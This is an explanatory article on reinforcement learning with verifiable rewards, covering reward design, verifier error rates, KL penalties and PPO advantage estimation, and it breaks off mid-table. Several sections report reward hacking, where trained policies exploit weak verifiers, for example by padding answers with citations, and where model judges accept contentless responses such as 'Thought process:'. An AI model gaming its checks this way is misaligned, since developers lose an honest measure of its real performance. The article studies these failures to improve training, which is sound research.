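# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: reward functions, PPO and GRPO, and KL penalties against reward hacking

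## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes responses to a problem, a program called the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that accepted responses become more probable. The usual tasks are mathematics problems, programming problems, and instructions that set exact conditions, such as a word limit. Developers apply RLVR after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it.

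Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples in which the verifier checks the model's answer but not how the model reached it. In the first, the model must add all the primes below 20. It works through the addition and puts its final answer, 77, in a box. The verifier extracts the boxed number, compares it with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1 because they match. In the second, the model must write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The verifier runs the code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and returns 1 only if all the outputs are right.

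### The contrast with human feedback

RLVR grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which ones people prefer. The reward model's score is used as the reward. RLHF suits requests such as "explain opportunity cost", where there is no stored answer to check against and responses are judged on clarity and completeness.

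In RLHF, the score only approximates what people want. Lambert writes that the score and the real quality of the responses usually rise together for a while, then quality falls as the score keeps rising. Models have learned to write long, confident, unhelpful answers, or to repeat rare tokens that happen to score well. Lambert considers this over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model.

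Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the training loop but replaces the reward model with a verifier. The verifier's check takes little compute and needs no human labelling. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), who introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's reward. The results were noisier than with the verifier alone. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers report that they avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit these models in large training runs.

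### Where the method came from

Language models were trained on checked answers before the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" existed. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) traces one line of this work to Uesato and colleagues, who rewarded a model only for a correct final answer and did not constrain its reasoning. In 2022 and 2023, the methods STaR and TRICE used known answers to improve a model's written reasoning. VinePPO later used a reward of one or zero to train models on school and competition mathematics, and other groups based rewards on the results of running code or checking formal proofs.

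The name comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Lambert, the report's first author, recalls that the team had planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The final name also covers tasks without a single true answer, such as programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests. The team trained on 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable conditions. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. The team says that earlier work had already used the method for mathematics alone, and that their contribution was to make it one stage in training a general-purpose model.

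Much larger gains followed within months. OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 and described how it was trained. For one version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples. Fixed rules determined the reward by checking the answer and the format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Lambert's book lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025.

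*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models. By October 2026, developers were extending it to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where the verifier is often another language model applying a list of criteria.

### A language model as a policy

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To answer a prompt $x$, the model samples a token $y_1$, appends it to the text, samples $y_2$, and continues until it produces an end marker. The tokens together form the response $y$. Reinforcement learning calls such a rule for choosing actions a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm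 is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02.

The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, where the expectation is over prompts $x$ and responses $y$ sampled from the policy. If the reward is 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest, the expected reward on a prompt is the pass rate, the probability that the verifier accepts the policy's response.

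### The policy gradient and the baseline

Neural networks normally learn by following the slope of the quantity to be improved. A verifier offers no slope: it runs a program and returns a number. The policy gradient gets round this by differentiating the policy's probabilities instead. For a single prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, this sum is also an average over the policy's own responses:

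$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

This leads to REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples some responses, computes the direction in parameter space that would make each one more probable, and multiplies that direction by the response's reward. It then averages these products and moves the parameters a small step along the average. In this simplest form, every token in a response receives the same weight, whether or not it affected the reward.

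The average is correct, but estimates from a few samples scatter widely around it. As Lambert explains, subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward can reduce the scatter, provided that $b$ does not depend on the response it is applied to. The expected gradient stays the same because the subtracted part averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

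The probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

A policy with one parameter and two possible responses shows how a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. If the right response has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ for the right response and $-p$ for the wrong one. At $p = 0.5$, with rewards of 1 and 0, a single sample gives an estimate of either 0.5 or 0, and the average is 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for the right response and $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$ for the wrong one, so every sample yields the exact gradient. A wrong response now also increases $p$, whereas without the baseline it left the policy unchanged.

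The average reward is a common baseline, but it doesn't always reduce the variance. In the same example, it removes the variance altogether at $p = 0.5$ but raises it from 0.0064 to 0.0576 at $p = 0.8$. The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better a response did than expected. PPO and GRPO, the two dominant algorithms in RLVR, differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

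### KL divergence

Nothing in the policy gradient keeps the model close to its starting point. A policy that gains on mathematics may lose its ability to write plain prose, and the reward will not register the loss. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the policy has drifted from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

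$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model gives two possible responses probabilities of 0.5 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$. Swapping the distributions gives 0.511, so the order matters. The formula weights each response by how often the policy now produces it, so responses that the reference model would almost never write incur a large penalty once the policy produces them often.

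A KL penalty subtracts this KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, from the expected reward. The penalty in RLVR comes from RLHF, where it limits how far the policy can move to exploit errors in the reward model. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models no longer use it.

### Reward hacking

The standard formal account of such exploitation comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the training optimises. Write $J_{\text{true}}$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}$ for a policy's expected reward under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

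$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms of equal value. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the robot cleans half as many rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot can only clean a room or leave it, then raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

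That second case is fragile. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, those that choose at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Language models are stochastic policies, and in RLVR a single wrong response that the verifier accepts is enough to make the reward hackable. Suppose the verifier accepts one wrong response to a prompt as well as the right one. A policy that gives the right response half the time and a rejected one otherwise has a pass rate of 0.5 and is correct half the time. Switching to a policy that always gives the accepted wrong response raises the pass rate to 1 but lowers accuracy to 0.

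Hackability in this sense is easy to satisfy, because it requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training would ever move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) ties the definition to practice by comparing the trained policy with a base policy. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) track both quantities through training, using the pass rate as the proxy and the probability of a correct response as the true reward. The two differ because of accepted errors, which are responses that pass the verifier but fail the intended task.

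Suppose a policy starts with a pass rate of 0.60 and a hack share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong, of one in six. It is then correct half the time. If training raises the pass rate to 0.80 and the hack share to one in four, correctness rises to 0.60, so the policy is better at the task even though it produces more accepted errors. If the hack share rises to one half instead, correctness falls to 0.40. Only the second outcome is reward hacking, but the reward curve doesn't reveal which one occurred, because the pass rate rises to 0.80 in both.

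### Does a checked reward leave anything to hack?

Several texts that teach the method say that verifiable rewards prevent reward hacking. The lecture notes *RL from Verifiable Rewards* state that checked rewards eliminate the proxy problem "entirely" and that "there is no reward model to hack". Srivastava and Aggarwal write that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking", since a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Lambert makes the milder, empirical claim that most developers do without a reward model in mathematics and code because models there are "robust to over-optimization".

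Others argue that a verifier is one more proxy. Gupta and Joshi write that "a verifier is not an oracle", and Moya and colleagues build their theory on the same premise. The compiler argument seems weak here because a policy doesn't need to trick the compiler, which checks only that code is well formed. Tests show how the code behaves only on the tested inputs, and even the proof checker Lean certifies a formal statement without certifying that the statement captures the original problem. Srivastava and Aggarwal acknowledge this problem in the same section, warning that a policy will exploit the gaps in an incomplete test suite.

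Experiments give the opposing view some support. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each of seven degraded verifiers, modelled on shortcuts that practitioners take, and used an exact verifier to measure the true reward of every response. Against one of the degraded verifiers, the policy learned to pad its answers with citations, and in every replication it ended with a lower true reward than a policy trained on the exact verifier. The researchers weakened these verifiers on purpose, so the result does not show how often verifiers in ordinary use fail this way.

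It is also unclear how much a KL penalty helps. Lambert and colleagues found that average scores across their benchmarks usually fell as they lowered $\beta$ and let the policy drift further from the reference model, which suggests that the penalty helps preserve performance. Moya and colleagues point out that the penalty uses only the policy and the verifier, neither of which can distinguish a correct response from an incorrect one that the verifier accepts. They prove that no correction limited to this information can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct responses.

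## How does a check become a reward, and when is it binary or soft?

A verifier for mathematics extracts the final answer from a written solution, normalises it, compares it with a stored answer and returns a score. For example, a prompt might ask for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, with 0.5 as the stored answer. If the response ends with a boxed 1/2 followed by a full stop, the verifier should ignore the full stop and treat 1/2 as equal to 0.5.

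Developers usually instruct the policy to box its final answer so that the verifier can find it. A correct answer outside the box may receive no reward. Models that reason at length can also write down answers that they later abandon, so the verifier described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) takes the answer that appears after the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift a model's measured accuracy on the MATH problems by up to 10 points.

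Normalisation removes differences that don't change an answer's meaning. The program strips spaces, dollar signs and trailing punctuation, and rewrites typesetting commands in a standard form. In the example, this leaves 1/2.

The simplest check accepts only identical strings, so it would reject 1/2 if the stored answer is 0.5. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a more tolerant sequence of checks. It first accepts identical strings. If the strings differ, it accepts numbers that agree to within one part in 10,000. If that fails too, it uses SymPy, a computer algebra program, to test whether the two expressions are equal. The numerical step accepts 1/2, and the verifier returns a reward of 1. Sometimes SymPy crashes or runs out of time without returning a result, in which case the training code usually records a 0.

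For a programming problem, the verifier stores tests instead of an answer. It extracts the code from the response, runs it on each test's input in an isolated environment with a time limit, and compares the output with the expected one. Usually it returns 1 only if every test passes.

Instructions with exact conditions can be checked without a stored answer. A prompt might ask for a product description of fewer than 100 words that contains no commas. One function counts the words and another searches for commas. Neither checks that the text describes the product, so 50 words on any subject would pass if they contained no commas.

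### The Tülu 3 reward and its data

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues define the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the verifier finds the response correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 10$. They chose this value after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. The prompts came from three sources:

| Source | Prompts | What the verifier checks |
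|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set | 7,473 | The last number in the response matches the stored answer |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | The extracted answer matches, under a lenient extraction rule |
| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | A separate function for each type of constraint |
| Total | 29,946 | |

The team built the instruction prompts by adding constraints to ordinary requests from an earlier training set. The constraints came from a published list of templates, each with its own verification function.

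The size of $\alpha$ matters only in relation to the other terms in the objective, such as the KL penalty. Dividing the whole objective by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, so a reward of 10 with $\beta = 0.05$, the setting for the final 8-billion-parameter model, is equivalent to a reward of 1 with $\beta = 0.005$. A comparison of $\beta$ across papers therefore has to take the size of the reward into account. (GRPO in its original form rescales the rewards within each group, which cancels $\alpha$.)

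### Format rewards and other added terms

Few recipes base the reward only on the verifier's result. Training limits the length of each response, and some responses reach the limit before the model produces its end marker. Lambert and colleagues gave these a penalty of −10, so a response cut off before reaching an answer scored worse than a complete wrong one. The penalty teaches the policy to finish, but it also lowers the reward for sound reasoning that runs long, and Gupta and Joshi count it as a source of noise in the reward.

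*DeepSeek-R1* describes a score for R1-Zero that adds two equally weighted terms, a reward for a correct answer and a format reward for enclosing the reasoning between designated tags. If each term is worth 1, a response that satisfies both scores 2, and a response that satisfies only one scores 1. The policy can earn the format reward even on prompts it cannot solve.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. For an English prompt, a chain of reasoning with 900 English words out of 1,000 earns 0.9. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek kept it, which shows that the reward in RLVR can include goals other than correctness. With the language reward added, R1's total reward was no longer binary, although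 the check on the answer was still binary.

### Where soft rewards come from

A soft reward gives credit between the extremes. For code, the obvious choice is the share of tests passed. For text without a fixed answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one at a time. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a language model writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and the list stays fixed during training. If $\rho(x,y,c_k)$ is 1 when the verifier finds that the response meets criterion $c_k$ and 0 when it does not, the reward over $K$ criteria is

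$$R_{\text{soft}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho(x,y,c_k).$$

A response that meets two of three criteria earns 2/3, whereas a strict verifier would give it 0.

A language model that compares a response with a reference answer can also supply a soft reward, through the probability it assigns to its own verdict. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, show such a verifier the question, the reference answer $a$ and the last line of the response, $y_{\text{last}}$, and have it output 1 or 0. If $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier and $c$ is the verdict it produces, the soft reward is

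$$r = \begin{cases} \pi_\phi(1 \mid x, a, y_{\text{last}}) & \text{if } c = 1, \\ 1 - \pi_\phi(0 \mid x, a, y_{\text{last}}) & \text{if } c = 0, \\ 0 & \text{for any other output.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the verifier gives the verdict 1 a probability of 0.7 and the verdict 0 a probability of 0.3. Both upper lines then give 0.7. A binary reward sampled from the same verifier would be 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so it would also average 0.7. The soft reward here removes the randomness of a single verdict, but it doesn't correct the verifier, so the response still earns 0.7 if its answer is wrong.

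*RLPR* (2025) uses no verifier and instead bases the reward on the probability the policy assigns to the tokens of the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report a test of this reward against human labels on general questions. The reward was higher for the correct response than for the incorrect one in about 90% of pairs, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one.

### Four programs under two rewards

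Suppose the task is to write a function that returns true if a number is prime and false if it is not. The tests are the numbers 1 to 10, of which four (2, 3, 5 and 7) are prime. The policy writes four programs:

| Program | Tests passed | Binary reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B: correct except that it calls 1 a prime | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C: returns false for every number | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
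| D: correct method, but with true and false swapped | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The binary reward ranks A first and ties the other three, while the soft reward ranks all four in the order A, B, C, D. With the average reward as the baseline, the binary advantages are 0.75 for A and −0.25 for each of the others, so training makes B less probable even though it is one line away from correct. The soft advantages are 0.375, 0.275, −0.025 and −0.625, so training makes B more probable.

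Partial credit helps most on hard problems. If the policy had written only B, C and D, the binary rewards would all be 0 and there would be nothing to learn from. The soft rewards would average 0.5, giving B an advantage of 0.4.

C, however, now has an advantage of 0.1, so training makes a program that does no work more probable, just because most of the test inputs happen not to be prime. C also gets a much higher soft reward than D, although D needs only a trivial repair and C has no method for identifying primes. The share of tests passed can be a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct.

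Partial credit can also rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that always writes B has an average soft reward of 0.9 but never solves the task. A policy that writes A half the time and D half the time averages only 0.5, but it solves the task on half its attempts. A binary reward on the same tests ranks the second policy higher.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes a grader with a category between good and bad. The grader's verdicts in that category often didn't match experts' preferences. The developers mapped the grades to two values instead and report a clearer learning signal and faster convergence.

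### Binary against soft in one experiment

Su and colleagues compared binary and soft rewards. They wanted to extend RLVR to subjects such as medicine, law and economics, where reference answers are often phrases or sentences. In their exam data, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions from other subjects had a single numerical answer that rules could check.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 school mathematics problems and, separately, on 30,000 college questions from many subjects. The rule-based verifier's binary reward depended on whether the reference answer appeared in the response. Its soft reward was the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words the two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. The model-based verifiers were Qwen2.5-72B and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained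 on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. They repeated the comparison with REINFORCE and two of its variants, RLOO and REINFORCE++. The table gives the trained policies' accuracy in per cent. Before training, accuracy was 43.4% in mathematics and 15.0% on the college questions.

| Algorithm | Verifier | Maths, binary | Maths, soft | College, binary | College, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | rules | 57.2 | 41.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
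| REINFORCE | 7B model | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| RLOO | rules | 58.5 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 16.6 |
| RLOO | 7B model | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | rules | 56.5 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 21.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B model | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |

The rule-based soft reward did badly everywhere, and with REINFORCE it left the policy worse at mathematics than before training. Word overlap is a poor measure of correctness. If the reference answer is "the pressure rises", the wrong answer "the pressure falls" scores 0.5 because the two answers share two of their four distinct words, while the right answer "it increases" scores 0.

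With the 7B verifier, the choice between binary and soft rewards made almost no difference in mathematics. Su and colleagues suggest that this is because the verifier's probabilities there are already close to 0 or 1. On the college questions, the soft reward gained 3.9 points with REINFORCE and 1.9 with RLOO, but nothing with REINFORCE++. With the 72B verifier, it gained 3.7 points with REINFORCE and 2.2 with RLOO, but lost 1.5 with REINFORCE++. Su and colleagues attribute the gains to more cautious scores on ambiguous answers, but the gains depend so much on the algorithm that they are weak evidence for soft rewards in general.

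The reported accuracy also calls for caution because Qwen2.5-72B both graded the test answers and supplied the verdicts used to train the 7B verifier. If the policy learned to write wrong answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepts, both the reward and the reported accuracy would rise. The researchers found that Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which makes this less of a worry for ordinary answers.

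### False negatives and accepted errors

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct response that goes unrewarded because the verifier rejects it, such as 1/2 when the stored answer is 0.5 and the program compares only strings. An accepted error, which much of the literature calls a false positive, is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts and rewards. The two have different effects on training.

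The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. Many studies report recall and precision instead. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, so it is one minus the hack share.

Precision depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 2% of incorrect ones. If 500 of 1,000 responses are correct, it accepts 450 correct and 10 incorrect responses, so the hack share (the fraction of accepted responses that are incorrect) is 2%. If the problems are hard and only 50 responses are correct, it accepts 45 correct and 19 incorrect, and the hack share is 30%. Precision measured on easy problems can therefore greatly overstate precision on hard ones.

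### How often do rules and tests fail?

Rule-based verifiers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected responses to problems from four mathematics training sets, had GPT-4o label them as right or wrong, and confirmed on a sample that its labels matched human judgement. They ran three widely used verifiers on the responses of a strong reasoning model. Precision was about 99% or higher throughout, but recall was lower, especially on harder problems. The simplest verifier, which mainly compares strings, had a recall of 92% on MATH and 78% on the harder Skywork-OR1 set. Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library that parses mathematical notation, reached 95% and 88%. On general science questions, none of the three reached 60%.

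One rejected answer was 45°, where the stored answer was $\pi/4$. Recall also fell when stronger models wrote the responses. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve more of the complex problems, whose answers the rules are more likely to misjudge.

*TinyV* (2025) examined responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected in a large mathematics dataset. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This is a share of the rejected responses, not of the correct ones, so it isn't a false-negative rate and is compatible with a recall of 0.9. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was a difference in language, for instance when the stored answer or the response contained ordinary words.

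In a 2026 audit, Xin looked for the cause of such failures without using a model's responses, which someone would have had to judge.

Xin rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so that every rejection would be a false negative. Four verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them, both configurations of Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration, which suggests that simple cleaning would remove most of them. A policy doesn't produce these variants at equal rates, so the percentages don't estimate how often the verifiers fail in training.

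The audit also found that the cascade with the tolerance of one part in 10,000 systematically accepts some wrong answers. When the stored answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000. When the stored answer was smaller, it accepted none of them. Answers in the AIME competition never exceed 999, so the flaw would not show up there, but it would on counting problems with large answers.

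Tests for code tend to fail in the opposite direction, because a short test suite leaves much of a program's behaviour unchecked. Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements:

- When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80-fold, models' measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%.
- On 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong and still passed. This shows how many tasks are open to attack, not how often ordinary wrong patches pass.
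- Tests that a language model wrote to close such gaps were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the correct patch.

In the last result, the new tests replaced false positives with false negatives, so making a verifier stricter doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends toward false positives or false negatives depends on what it checks and who built it.

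### How often do model-based verifiers fail?

A language model can recognise that 45° and $\pi/4$ are the same angle, so it can recover many of the correct answers that rules reject. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that uses a model only when the rules reject a response. With their best model-based verifier, the hybrid raised recall on the Skywork-OR1 set from 0.88 to 0.98, while precision stayed at about 0.98. The hybrid can only add acceptances, so it reduces false negatives but cannot correct the rules' false positives.

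On its own, a model-based verifier can be much less reliable than a rule-based one. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 problems from MATH in which a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

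Model judges can accept a response that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the reference answer and one of ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Thought process:". The questions came from five sets, three of them in mathematics. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set. The last column gives the judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary responses with human labels.

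| Judge | Accepted, average (%) | Accepted, worst case (%) | VerifyBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 92.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 94.30 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 94.15 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | 95.00 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | 67.65 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 95.70 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.45 |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted the empty strings more than four times as often. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence of how it treats the unusual ones a policy can produce during training. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

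Zhao and colleagues trained their own judge, Master-RM. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as incorrect and added them to the judge's training data. None of the ten test strings was among these fragments. Master-RM still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test and got a very different result for Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time. The prompts probably explain much of the gap. Huang and colleagues' prompt for untrained judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K. On NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking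 the judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably help. Combined with a majority vote over five verdicts, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Rubrics divide the judgement into smaller parts, but a model still has to judge each part. A 2026 study cited by Gupta and Joshi checked a weak judge against a panel of stronger models. The judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics, and wrongly rejected 6.8% and 4.4% of met criteria, respectively. The rubric itself can also be incomplete. In another study, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when the rubric's writer had seen a reference answer, and 32.0 when the writer had not. A more accurate judge would not close that gap, because it would apply the same criteria.

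## How does PPO turn one final reward into token-by-token updates?

A verifier returns one number for a whole response. The response may run to thousands of tokens, and the number doesn't show which of them led to the right or wrong answer. Working out how much credit each token should get is called the credit assignment problem.

Steps in a solution can differ greatly in importance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TPPO* by having a policy complete partial solutions many times and counting how often it succeeded. The success rate fell by 99 percentage points after one incorrect claim, "The only solution is x=0", and rose by 43 points after one correct step in a counting problem. REINFORCE would give every token in a response the same weight.

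Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from a partial response. Changes in the prediction indicate which tokens helped. PPO then updates the policy through a clipped objective, which limits how much it can gain from changing a token's probability. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes a batch of responses, and the verifier scores them.
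2. The value model makes a prediction at every token, and the training code computes an advantage for each token.
3. The training code goes through the batch, often several times, and updates both networks.
4. The updated policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the next batch.

### The value model

The value model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number instead of token probabilities. Write $s_t$ for the prompt together with all tokens before position $t$. The value model estimates

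$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y) \mid s_t\big].$$

If the reward is 1 or 0, this is the probability that the policy will go on to produce an accepted response. Before the first token, it equals the pass rate.

In the simplest version, the model is trained to predict the final reward at every position by minimising the squared error. Every position in an accepted response therefore has a target of 1, even at a token that made success less likely. The model can still learn different values for different positions, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average final reward of responses with the same beginning. If 400 of 1,000 such responses are accepted, the best prediction at that point is 0.4.

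### From predictions to advantages

The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how much the outlook changed with one token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero before the last token unless the recipe adds other terms. The discount factor $\gamma$ controls how much later rewards count, and RLVR recipes usually set it to 1. The value after the last token is 0.

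Suppose the policy answers the earlier coin problem with three tokens, "1", "/" and "2". The value model predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.5 after "1" and 0.8 after "/". The final reward is 1, so the TD errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

A single TD error is already an estimate of the token's advantage, but it relies heavily on the value model. Adding up the next $k$ errors gives an estimate that looks further ahead. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end, the intermediate values cancel:

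$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1} = V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

Once the sum reaches the end of the response, it equals the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, averages the estimates for all $k$ with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. With the discount factor restored, the average is

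$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

For the coin problem with $\gamma = 1$, the advantages are:

| Token | Value before it | TD error | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.566 | 0.1 |
| / | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.3 |
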